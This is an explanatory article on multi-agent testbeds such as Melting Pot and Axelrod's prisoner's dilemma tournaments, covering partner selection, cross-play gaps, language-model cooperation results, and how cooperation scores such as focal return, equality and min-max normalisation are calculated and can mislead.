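# Multi-agent testbeds: measuring cooperation and competition among AI agents

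## What a test with several agents measures

A multi-agent testbed is a game or simulated world in which several AI agents act together, with software that scores how each one does. Researchers use these testbeds to study how agents compete, coordinate, bargain and share resources, none of which happens when an agent works alone. The games range from a two-by-two table of payoffs to simulated kitchens and berry fields, and the agents range from ten-line programs to large language models. An episode is one complete run of the game. An agent's return is the total reward it collects during an episode, such as points, coins or dishes delivered. Most published scores are returns averaged over many episodes, or quantities that researchers calculate from returns, such as win rates.

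An ordinary benchmark gives every agent the same questions, but in a shared game the test each agent faces depends partly on the other players. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, note that any change to one agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) changes the environment that the others face, so a policy that works against one set of co-players may be useless against another. An agent's return (the reward it accumulates) therefore measures how well it does with the particular co-players in the test.

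### One strategy, different partners

The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each of the four possible outcomes is shown as a pair of numbers, with the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Other payoffs work too if they meet the general conditions given in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). These are T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for joint cooperation, P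 for joint defection and S for cooperating alone. The second inequality means that two players score more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

When the game is repeated 200 times, a player using tit for tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the partner's previous move. With a partner that always cooperates, tit for tat earns 600 points. With a partner that always defects, it earns 199, nothing on the first move and 1 point on each of the others. Constant defection earns 1,000 points against the unconditional cooperator and 204 against tit for tat. Which of the two strategies scores higher therefore depends on the partner. Constant defection earns 400 points more than tit for tat would when the partner always cooperates, but 396 fewer when the partner plays tit for tat.

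The scores of real entrants vary as much. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament with this payoff table and 200-move matches, and *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores. Tit for tat scored 600 with each of five other programs and 225 with JOSS, a near-copy of tit for tat that occasionally defects unprovoked. Each such defection makes the two programs retaliate back and forth.

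Language models do something similar. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, used the same payoffs with four open models from 2024 and asked for one-word answers. The three larger models cooperated with one another in every round and earned 3 points each time. When paired with the small Llama-3-8B, which defects, each of them ended up defecting too and earned about 1 point a round.

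### Types of game

What we can learn from a return also depends on how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. The smallest example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point to the other if they differ. In a common-interest game, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. A widely used testbed of this kind is Overcooked, in which cooks in a cramped kitchen share the reward for every dish they deliver.

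A mixed-motive game lies between pure cooperation and pure competition. In the game called battle of the sexes, a couple choose between the opera and a football match. If they meet at the opera, the first scores 2 and the second scores 1. Those scores are reversed if they meet at the football, and both score 0 if they go to different places. Both therefore want to meet, but they prefer different places.

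In some mixed-motive games, called social dilemmas, each player gains by defecting, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case. With more players, the dilemma often concerns a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed to it. In Clean Up, one of the games in Melting Pot, players earn reward by harvesting berries, which grow poorly if the river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns no reward, so a player who never cleans does better than one who does, as long as someone else cleans it.

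Games of pure conflict are a small part of the space of possible games, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), although much of the best-known research had concentrated on them. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a clear majority of the test scenarios involve mixed motives. The type of game limits what a score can show. In a zero-sum game the players' returns always add up to zero, so the group's total carries no information. Helpful play can distinguish a generous agent from a selfish one in a mixed-motive game, but not in a common-interest game, where both have the same reason to help.

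### Self-play and cross-play

Most published results use one of two arrangements of partners. In self-play, an agent meets copies of itself or partners it trained with. In cross-play, it meets agents built or trained separately. In a two-player team game, J(a, b) is the average return when a takes the first seat and b the second. If one training run produces the pair (a₁, a₂) and another produces (b₁, b₂), the self-play return of the first pair is J(a₁, a₂), and the cross-play return is ½[J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂)].

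Agents can score far lower with an unfamiliar partner than with the one they trained with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Overcooked V2, a later version of the kitchen game. In one layout, agents trained by self-play averaged 172 points with their own partner and 36 with a partner from another run of the same training program. In another layout, the averages were 145 and −81. Each pair had settled on arbitrary conventions that other partners didn't share. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends this comparison as an easy check, since agents that fail with another run of their own training method are unlikely to succeed with people. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because two runs of one method have much in common that a stranger would not share.

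Language models have shown smaller gaps. When GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to play the first kitchen layout, the programs scored 198 with their own partner and 191 with programs from separate sessions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), mixed teams of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between the two models' self-play results in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own. This is preliminary evidence from one pairing of models. Self-play can also make a language model look worse than it is. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of a model did well when they had to pick the same action but badly when they had to pick different ones, because identical reasoning led both to the same choice.

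### Four targets of measurement

A test may measure an agent's skill at winning, its ability to coordinate with partners who share its goal, its willingness to cooperate when nothing forces it to, or its effect on everyone else. Axelrod's tournament shows how far these can diverge.

| | Tit for tat | JOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per match | 504 | 304 |
| Place on points, of 15 | 1st | 12th |
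| Opponents it outscored, of 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Average score of its opponents against it | 500 | 292 |

The last two rows follow from the match scores that Rapoport and colleagues print. (They write that another program, FELD, won the most matches, but by their match scores FELD won 10 and JOSS won 12.) Tit for tat can never finish a match ahead, because it defects only in reply. It won the fewest matches but earned the most points, and its partners earned nearly as much as it did. JOSS outscored almost every opponent, often by a few points, while both sides ended up near 300. The pattern also held across a 2004 tournament with 223 entries, where Rapoport and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.45 between matches won and points earned.

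Testers most often leave out the bottom row of the table, which is the average return of the players who are not under test. Leibo and colleagues propose it as a secondary measure, to give a hint of how an agent might affect the people around it.

Models with similar coordination rates can also differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 language models through 38 games. Their coordination rates all lay between 62% and 85%, while their cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's cooperation rate can also depend on how its partner behaves. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. At those rates, it would cooperate about 84% of the time with a partner that cooperates 90% of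 the time, and about 22% with one that cooperates 20% of the time. The stronger models in the study faced only fixed strategies, whereas the cheaper ones, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. GPT-5 Nano defected against nearly every opponent, so the difference between the two models is real, but its exact size depends partly on the choice of opponents.

An agent may also fail to help because it lacks the skill. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which ten copies of one model hold different pieces of information and need one another's pieces to complete tasks. Agents lose nothing by sending a piece, and the instructions tell all of them to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, the agents had only to ask and to submit finished tasks, which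 tests competence. When software made the requests, the agents had to decide whether to answer, which tests cooperation. OpenAI's o3 reached 94.9% of perfect play on competence and 15.2% on cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 25.6% and 86.4%. With nothing automated, both did poorly (16.9% and 30.5%), and those scores alone would not have shown that o3's weakness was cooperation and Gemini's was competence.

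Automating the requests isolates one part of what models do, but it also seems to change how some of them behave. A third model, o3-mini, had a response rate of 94.6% in the ordinary game and completed half the possible tasks, yet it fell to 17.2% when software issued the requests.

An agent's willingness to cooperate doesn't reveal its motive. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) distinguish agents' willingness to cooperate from their means of doing so, such as a message channel or a reputation to protect, and argue that quite different motives can produce the same behaviour. An agent may help its copy because it cares about the copy's success or because the two share a goal. These explanations predict different behaviour only when the copy's gain is the agent's loss.

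The last round of a game of known length is also useful to examine, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Affonso takes Claude's result as a sign of cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not reason backwards from the end.

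### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a model plus a harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and turns its reply into a move. The harness may also keep a memory, do arithmetic or enforce the rules, so two agents with the same model can play quite differently. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which every team had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and submitted only the harness, so the ranking compares harnesses. To compare models, a test would keep the harness fixed and change only the model. In the kitchen experiments of Chirra and colleagues, the harness was a set of programming tools. The model wrote a program before play began, and the program chose all the moves.

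An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts without knowing the game or its rules. It tries actions, and training adjusts its policy towards those that bring reward. In the benchmark runs of Agapiou and colleagues, this took a billion steps per agent. The resulting policy cannot run in another game, because the observations and actions are different. A language model can read the rules and play at once, with no change to its parameters. It has not absorbed the habits of training partners in that game, but it brings habits from the rest of its training, and the wording of the rules can trigger them. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, the larger models no longer cooperated without exception.

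### From submitted strategies to language-model arenas

In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs to play it, and received 14. Each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won on total points. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entries, and Axelrod concluded that a good strategy is nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Later work has narrowed that conclusion. Eight of the original programs never defected first, and Rapoport and colleagues found that when those eight played only one another, tit for tat tied for last place. Knight and colleagues repeated the second tournament 25,000 times using its surviving Fortran code, and tit for tat won 63% of the repeats. When they added 209 newer strategies, the best of the original entries, which was not tit for tat,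 came 16th.

A contest of this kind tests each agent against whatever other people submit. Melting Pot, which DeepMind researchers published in 2021, replaced the submissions with a background population, a fixed set of co-players that the agents under test never meet in training. The 2024 Concordia contest applied this design to language models, with agents from 25 teams. In 2025 TextArena and Kaggle Game Arena began pitting general-purpose language models against each other in games and publishing skill ratings, which predict how often one agent beats another. Affonso's 38 games, from 2026, use both fixed strategies and other models as opponents. The rating arenas resemble Axelrod's contest in that the opponents are whichever agents have entered, and the field changes as new models arrive.

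## Building test scenarios with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot tests every agent with the same background population, which it keeps out of training. It calls the agents under test focal agents. The substrate is the world and its rules, including the map, the objects and what earns reward. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and a fixed number of focal agents.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate the aim with self-driving cars. A manufacturer can't know in advance whether its cars will make up most of the traffic or only a few vehicles among human drivers and rival makes, and the proportion may change from day to day. The cars have to drive well in either case, alongside drivers they have never encountered.

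### From training to test

Researchers may train the focal agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. They may even let an agent see the other players' rewards and observations during training, although a policy that depends on this information will do badly in the test, where it is missing. Only the background population is off limits. The suite is open source, so this rule relies on researchers' honesty.

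Training produces a focal population, typically one policy for each player in the game. Each scenario fills some of the player slots from the focal population and the rest from the background population. The agents' parameters then stay fixed, so they can't train with their new partners, but an agent with a memory can still respond to what it sees within an episode, for example by copying a partner's last move. The main score is the average return of the focal players alone.

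In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority. These scenarios usually test whether the cooperation that agents developed in training survives when a few unfamiliar players join, such as players who take and never contribute. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority, and the scenarios usually test whether they can notice how the majority behaves and fit in. In the game Allelopathic Harvest, for example, sixteen players replant berry patches, and berries of each colour ripen faster the more of that colour there is. One scenario puts four focal agents that prefer red berries among twelve players who plant green, and the four do best by accepting green.

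In universalization mode, the software draws one focal policy and puts a copy of it in every slot, leaving no background players. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that policy. Researchers could easily train for this, so Leibo and colleagues use it to diagnose faults and don't count it as a test of generalisation.

In the other two modes, the software draws a policy for each focal slot independently, so one policy may appear twice and another not at all. This penalises a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents train together on Clean Up, where players must keep a river clean for fruit to grow, and do well with two always cleaning and five always harvesting. If a scenario then fills four slots from this group, the chance that it draws no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. Universalization penalises the arrangement even more, because five times out of seven nobody cleans,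 and otherwise everybody cleans and nobody harvests. Agents do better if each can do both jobs and chooses based on what the others are doing. Leibo and colleagues found this fault in one of their own baseline algorithms. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, the algorithm scored well in self-play and in ordinary scenarios but poorly in universalization.

Melting Pot's penalty makes sense when nobody controls which agents will work together. An operator who always deploys the same team could reasonably want specialists, and a Melting Pot score would understate how well that team works.

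### Three of the games

Clean Up has seven players, who earn 1 point for each piece of fruit they pick in an orchard. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and above a certain level fruit stops growing altogether. A player can clean only the stretch of water just ahead, so cleaning means leaving the orchard while others eat. Players can also zap one another with a beam that removes the target for 50 steps. Agapiou and colleagues describe nine scenarios for this substrate, five of which show how much a player's best behaviour depends on how the other players behave.

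| Focal agents | Background players | What the background players do | What earns the focal agents most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Clean a great deal, whatever others do | Harvest, and leave the cleaning to them |
| 4 | 3 | Harvest and never clean | Clean together, then get back to the orchard in time |
| 3 | 4 | Clean for 200 steps, harvest for 200, and so on | Clean while the others harvest |
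| 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least two others are cleaning | Keep at least two cleaning some of the time |
| 5 | 2 | Clean when at least three others are cleaning | Get three cleaning at once, so that both join in |

In the first scenario, the focal agents score highest by contributing nothing, and a group that cleans out of habit loses points.

Commons Harvest tests restraint. Players earn 1 point for each apple they eat, and an eaten apple may grow back, depending on how many apples remain within two squares. The chance per step is 2.5% if three or more remain, 0.5% for two, 0.1% for one and zero for none. The average wait is therefore 40, 200 or 1,000 steps, and a whole episode in the 2021 version lasted 1,000 steps. A patch stripped bare never recovers. A lone player would have no reason to take the last apple until near the end of the episode, but in a group, someone else may eat any apple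 a player leaves. In version 2.0's two scenarios for the open map, five focal agents meet two players who overharvest. The overharvesters zap other players in only one of these scenarios. The focal agents need to harvest sparingly and drive the overharvesters away from the patches.

The "in the Matrix" games turn a payoff table into a world that players walk around in. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, players collect green items, which stand for cooperation, and red items, which stand for defection. When one player zaps another, the game pays both according to the mix of items each is carrying. In the 2021 version, mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 4 and the cooperator 0. If p is the green share of a player's items and q is the green share of the partner's, these payoffs work out to

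reward = 1 + 3q − p.

A player who switches entirely from red to green loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. If a player carrying three green items and one red meets a player carrying one green and three red, the first gets 1 point and the second gets 3. Players can't see what others are carrying, but they can watch what others pick up and respond.

In the 2021 version of these games, the player who did worse in an encounter sat out for 200 steps. In version 2.0, both players sit out, for 5 steps in the two-player games and 50 in the eight-player games. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even for games that kept the same name.

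### Making the background players

Leibo and colleagues call the background players bots and make them in three steps. The designer first decides how the bot should behave, then trains it, usually by reinforcement learning with a special reward. The game software records events such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and the designer can reward any of them. This makes the bot's task easier than that of the focal agents, which learn only from the image on the screen and the game's ordinary reward. Finally, the designer runs 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, some of which trained with the new one and some of which didn't, and rejects the new bot if it doesn't behave as intended. A check of this length catches gross failures but can miss rare ones. A bot that misbehaves in one episode out of 50 has a more than 50% chance of getting through 30 episodes without misbehaving.

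Some behaviour is hard to express as a single reward, such as that of the Clean Up bot that cleans only when others are cleaning. To build these bots, the designers train one network to pursue several simple goals, each tied to an event in the game. They switch the goal at random intervals and reward the network for pursuing the current one. During play, a short script chooses the goal. For the Clean Up bot, the script counts how many others are cleaning and sets the goal to cleaning if enough are. Agapiou and colleagues call this kind of bot a puppet.

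The designers also shaped bots by choosing which other bots they trained with. To get aggressive opponents that still played sensibly, they gave a bot the ordinary reward but trained it alongside others that earned extra reward for zapping. The bot became quick to attack but still tried to collect apples. They made pacifist bots by penalising every zap. For a less skilled cook, they used a copy of the skilled cook saved earlier in its training.

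Using bots removed much of the human labour of making new tests, so the suite grew quickly. It had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios in 2021, with two to sixteen players in each game. Version 2.0, in 2022, had over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. It also added roles, which let players in the same game have different views, actions or tastes. In Bach or Stravinsky, the suite's name for battle of the sexes, half the players are Bach fans and half are Stravinsky fans. In one scenario, a single Bach fan joins seven players who all choose Stravinsky. The software fills each focal slot with a policy trained for that role. Roles therefore allow a division of labour, though the game assigns it and the agents still do not work it out among themselves.

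### The baseline results of 2021 and 2022

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on the first suite. A3C was a well-established general method, V-MPO was a newer one with excellent results in single-player games, and OPRE was designed for games with several players. Each agent trained for a billion steps. Except in the zero-sum games, they also trained a version of each algorithm in which players shared their rewards, so each agent learned to raise the group's average return instead of its own.

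Several agents that did well in self-play did badly with unfamiliar partners, and the clearest cases involved shared rewards. In stag hunt, a player who hunts a stag gets a reward of 4 if the partner joins in and nothing otherwise, while a player who hunts a hare always gets 2. In stag hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the reward-sharing versions of A3C and OPRE matched the self-interested versions in self-play, but their scores fell much closer to random play in the test scenarios. Everyone they met in training cooperated, so they had learned only to cooperate, and defectors could exploit them.

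Yet in Clean Up, only reward-sharing agents learned to play significantly better than random, which is unsurprising because cleaning earns the cleaner nothing. Background players also earned more, on average, when they played with reward-sharing agents, except in the chemistry and cooking games, where those agents had not learned to do their part.

Agapiou and colleagues ran the experiments again on version 2.0, with three training runs per substrate instead of one. Self-interested agents again did better on average, and reward-sharing agents were again the only ones to learn Clean Up. But the reward-sharing agents now also did best in Prisoner's Dilemma, the open version of Commons Harvest and stag hunt, where defectors had exploited them the year before. The rules, the bots and the training set-up had all changed between the two studies, so it is unclear which change made the difference.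 The new results show that reward sharing is not always weak in stag hunt.

The ranking of the algorithms also changed. In 2021, V-MPO came first and A3C last. In 2022, A3C, renamed ACB, came first and OPRE last. The researchers attribute this mainly to a component that keeps learning stable when rewards vary greatly in size. V-MPO already had this component in 2021, but A3C gained it only afterwards. A gap between two algorithms on a suite of social games may therefore be unrelated to social behaviour.

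No agent did much better than random with strangers in the cooking games, Running with Scissors (a version of rock, paper, scissors) or Capture the Flag. The cooking failure is weak evidence about unfamiliar partners, because in 2021 no agent had learned to cook even in self-play. To treat all the games alike, Agapiou and colleagues left out the extra rewards that they say earlier researchers had given their cooks during training. In one scenario with a skilled cook, the agent that moved at random outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the cook's way. Cooking games are now less of an obstacle, as GPT-6 Astra's programs for Overcooked V2 show.

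### Results since then

*Beyond the high score* (2025) re-analyses the 26 submissions to a public 2023 contest across 51 scenarios. Most other progress has come on single games. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduces a learning rule for social dilemmas. The rule makes an agent more likely to choose actions that benefit another player if its dealings with that player have gone well so far, and less likely if they have gone badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produces something close to tit for tat.

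The new agents averaged 1.63 on the two scenarios of Commons Harvest's open map, where no other method scored above 0.94. On this scale, 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a self-interested agent trained directly on the scenario. A score above 1 is possible because self-interested agents tend to overharvest even when trained this way. Recordings of the games show the new agents keeping more of the apple bushes alive for longer. However, 1.63 is the score from the best of ten training runs, whereas Agapiou and colleagues averaged their baselines over three, so a typical run would probably have a smaller lead. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) has since applied the same rule to training language models.

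In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested a language-model agent on 30 of the official scenarios, from four substrates. The agent, built on GPT-4, writes down guesses about another player's strategy, uses each guess to predict what that player will do next, and keeps the guesses that predict well. It beat the reinforcement-learning agents on three of the four substrates. In the two-player version of Running with Scissors, the GPT-4 agent reliably worked out what its opponent was doing and won, while OPRE scored near zero in all nine scenarios. OPRE earned more overall in Prisoner's Dilemma, partly because the GPT-4 agent often crossed the map for items when closer ones were available.

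The baseline agents took a somewhat different test. Cross and colleagues gave their agent the rules in its prompt, a text description of the map instead of the image, and ready-made pathfinding code. They also ran only five episodes per scenario. Still, the results show that a language model could identify and exploit an unfamiliar strategy within a single episode, which the trained agents mostly failed to do. Descriptions of the bots have been public for years and may be in newer models' training data, which would make the partners less unfamiliar than the protocol requires.

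*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest result. Its agent learns to estimate the position and next action of a partner that is out of view. In a two-player version of a mining game from the suite, the agent averaged 213.5 points with three official bots it had not trained with, while two earlier methods averaged 171.3 and 153.1.

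Each of these three tests with unfamiliar partners covers between one and four of the suite's 50-odd substrates, so none shows how a method would perform across the whole suite. Other papers use the substrates without unfamiliar partners. Toledo and Prorok (2024), in *CoDreamer*, trained agents on four substrates and left out the test scenarios because they were studying cooperation among agents that learn together. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Prisoner's Dilemma to study whether game characters can keep distinct personalities. A result reported "on Melting Pot" may therefore come from agents that never met the background population.

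### Choosing co-players for a new test

The co-players in a new test can be scripted programs, trained bots or language models. A scripted program takes little compute to run, and its designer knows exactly what it will do. But writing one is laborious in a world where players navigate using images, so Melting Pot's designers trained the basic movements and scripted only the choice among them. A trained bot moves competently but may learn something other than what its designer wanted. A language model can talk and handle situations that nobody anticipated, which the conversational scenarios of the Concordia contest require. But calling a model at every step is expensive, and some episodes with the GPT-4 agent of Cross and colleagues cost more than $10.

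A cheaper option is to have a language model write the co-player once, as a program. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a model devise different ways to play a game and write code for each. For comparison, they had a model write a reward for each behaviour and trained a bot on it. The model that had written the code judged that the coded players behaved as described in 66% of trials, against 43% for the trained bots, so those percentages are not independent evidence. But agents that practised with the coded players also earned more with unfamiliar partners in all four games tested, and that result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. People had specified these test partners in advance, without a language model, which kept the choice of test partners separate from the model's choice of training partners.

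Testers should pair an agent with several unfamiliar partners and report its score with the worst of them as well as the average, because an average can hide a complete failure. Teiletche and colleagues trained cooks with between one and eight different partners, keeping the total amount of training the same, and tested them with four strangers. Every cook trained with only one or two kinds of partner scored about zero with at least one of the four, which a test with a single stranger could easily have missed. From three kinds upwards, the score with the worst partner rose sharply, and average scores levelled off after four kinds.

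Partners also need to differ in ways that matter to the task. Two older training methods in the same study produced practice partners that nearly all fetched onions. The agents that trained with them never put an onion in the pot, and when they were paired with the least compatible stranger, the team scored nothing. Test partners that all fetched onions would not have exposed this weakness, however many there were. To vary the partners, Yang and colleagues built 24 candidates for each map of a cooking game and kept the 12 whose behaviour differed most.

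Partners can also be too strange. Leibo and colleagues note that agents can do well in a scenario only if their training led them to explore behaviour like their partners'. If every agent fails with a bizarre partner, the scenario can't be used to compare them. It helps to vary the partners' skill, from expert to idle, and to design scenarios in pairs. In one of Melting Pot's territory games, one idle player joins four focal agents, and in a companion scenario one focal agent joins four idle players. An agent that scores well in the first but not the second probably didn't detect the idle players in either.

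If the agents will work with people, the best check on a set of artificial partners is whether people would rank the agents the same way. Yang and colleagues asked 66 participants to play the cooking game with the team's own agent and two others. The participants earned the most with the agent that had done best with the artificial partners, and they ranked it first most often.

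## Calculating a cooperation score

Melting Pot's main score for a scenario is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal agents. If a scenario has m focal agents, and Rᵢ is the average return of the agent in focal slot i over many episodes, then

focal per-capita return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m.

In an invented example from Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, four focal agents score 30, 26, 22 and 22 points, and three background players, who never clean, score 10, 20 and 30. The focal per-capita return is 100 / 4 = 25.

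The total for all seven players is 160. Although this total counts everyone, Agapiou and colleagues rule it out as a general measure of cooperation because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. A player who wins 80 of 100 rounds of matching pennies ends with 60 points and the opponent with −60, while two equal players end with about 0 each. The total is zero in both matches, but the focal return is 60 in the first and about 0 in the second.

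Focal return measures how well the focal agents score, so it reflects cooperation only where cooperating raises their scores. In the game Coins, two players collect coins of two colours. Any coin gives the collector 1 point, but collecting a coin of the partner's colour takes 2 points from the partner. A focal agent scores highest by keeping to its own colour if the partner retaliates, but by exploiting the partner and taking every coin it can if the partner never does. In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) limited their scenarios to ones where an agent can score well while also raising the group's total.

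The average also doesn't show how the points are shared. Focal returns of 100, 0, 0 and 0 would give 25 as well. And a few unusual episodes can change the mean a lot. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* checks for this with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. On that measure, the teams ranked in the same order, but their scores were much closer together.

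### Background return and equality

The background per-capita return is the same average for the players who are not under test. In the example it is (10 + 20 + 30) / 3 = 20. To interpret that number, we need to know what the same players earn with other partners. If they average 12 when a reference group fills the focal slots, the focal agents have raised the background players' average return by 8 points. With only three background players, one unusual result can change the average a lot. For this reason, Leibo and colleagues calculated the measure only for scenarios in which focal agents don't outnumber the background players.

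They also measured how evenly the background players' returns were spread, using one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|) / (2m Σᵢ rᵢ),

where m is now the number of background players and rᵢ is the return of player i, with any negative return counting as zero. The three returns in the example differ by 10, 20 and 10. The double sum counts each pair twice, which makes 80. The lower part is 2 × 3 × 60 = 360, so equality is 1 − 80/360, or 0.78.

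Leibo and colleagues write that equality is 0 when only one player has a positive return, but their formula gives 1/m. If one player has r points and the rest have none, the double sum is 2(m − 1)r and the lower part is 2mr, which leaves 1 − (m − 1)/m. The lowest possible equality is therefore 0.5 with two players, 0.33 with three and 0.06 with sixteen. *Beyond Task Performance* (2026) gives the matching upper limit for the Gini coefficient, (N − 1)/N for N agents. To compare groups of different sizes, a tester can stretch the scale so that it starts at zero:

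(equality − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

In the example this turns 0.78 into 0.67.

Counting negative returns as zero hides some harm, because returns of −50, 10 and 10 then get the same equality score as 0, 10 and 10. A group can also score high on equality because everyone is poor. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, in which five language-model agents share a resource, such as a lake of fish, for up to 12 months. Claude 3 Haiku's groups destroyed the resource in the first month of every run, yet their equality score was 91.0 out of 100, compared with 94.4 for GPT-4o, whose groups kept the resource going longest. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) likewise found inequality lowest after a collapse, when nobody was getting anything. If every return is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no value.

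Equality is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how much there was to share. In Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way, Leibo and colleagues found that reward-sharing agents greatly raised the background players' average return but slightly lowered their equality. Equality probably fell because only some background players found a cooperative partner. A tester who looked only at equality would have counted this against the agents.

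### Putting games on one scale

Returns from different games can't simply be averaged. In the 2021 results, the best agent earned 722.6 in one Clean Up scenario and 4.4 in one scenario about matching colours, so Clean Up would swamp the average. Both Melting Pot papers therefore rescale the returns in each scenario, a method called min-max normalisation:

score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return).

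If the worst agent tested in the Clean Up example earns 5 and the best earns 45, the focal agents score (25 − 5) / (45 − 5) = 0.5.

The random agent and the exploiter, a self-interested agent trained directly on the scenario, are included to mark the ends of the scale.

A score on this scale depends on which other agents took the test. If someone adds an agent that earns 65, the focal agents' score in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.33, even though their behavior hasn't changed. The 2023 contest avoided this by fixing the ends of the scale at the best and worst baselines from Agapiou and colleagues. *Beyond the high score* explains that an entry can score above 1 on that scale if it beats the best baseline, or below 0 if it does worse than the worst one.

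A very bad worst agent makes all the others look good, as happened in Coins. Suppose 100 coins appear in an episode, half of each colour. The partner takes only coins of its own colour until the focal agent takes one of them, and from then on the partner takes every coin it can reach.

| Focal agent | What happens | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Collects its own 50 coins | 50 |
| Defects | Gains 50 from half of all the coins, loses 50 because the partner takes 25 of its colour | 0 |
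| Moves at random | Soon takes a wrong coin, then loses nearly every coin to the partner | About −100 |

If the worst return is −100 and the best is 50, a defector with a return of 0 scores 100/150, or 0.67. If no agent learns to cooperate and the best return is 5, the defector scores 100/105, or 0.95. If the scale started at the return from mutual defection, the defector would score 0. Agapiou and colleagues report a case in which the random agent's return was a large negative number, so all the trained agents had high scores, but when the researchers watched them play, none had learned to cooperate.

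The random agent can also get a high normalised score. In a 2021 kitchen scenario, it earned 198.6, while the exploiter earned 268.9 and the self-interested V-MPO agents came last with 125.0. This gives the random agent a score of 0.51 on the min-max scale. In the version 2.0 scenario where it beat all the other agents by keeping out of a skilled cook's way, it scores 1, so a tester who saw only the normalised scores might conclude that it was an excellent teammate.

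The exploiter is meant to set the top of the scale, but it sometimes fails to learn the task. Agapiou and colleagues list scenarios from seven families of games in which it did no better than random play. In one Clean Up scenario, the other three players never clean, and a self-interested exploiter doesn't learn to clean either, so no fruit grows. In 2021, the exploiter earned 0.0 there. The reward-sharing V-MPO agents earned 28.4, the best result, which was therefore given a score of 1. The same agents averaged 188.6 when they played only with one another. The three free riders account for some of that difference, but a score of 1 is not evidence that 28.4 is close to the best possible result.

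Elsewhere, the exploiter failed because its opponents were too strong to learn against. In one scenario of King of the Hill, a team combat game, it scored −990.4, the same as the random agent.

A better exploiter can sometimes fix the scale. For Running with Scissors, Agapiou and colleagues replaced the failed exploiter with one trained by a different algorithm, and the new exploiter did well. For games that require cooperation, Leibo and colleagues suggest training exploiters that share their rewards. Whatever scale they use, testers should publish the raw returns and the scale's two end points with the scores. In a social dilemma, they should also give the returns from mutual cooperation and mutual defection if they can calculate them.

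### What other measures capture

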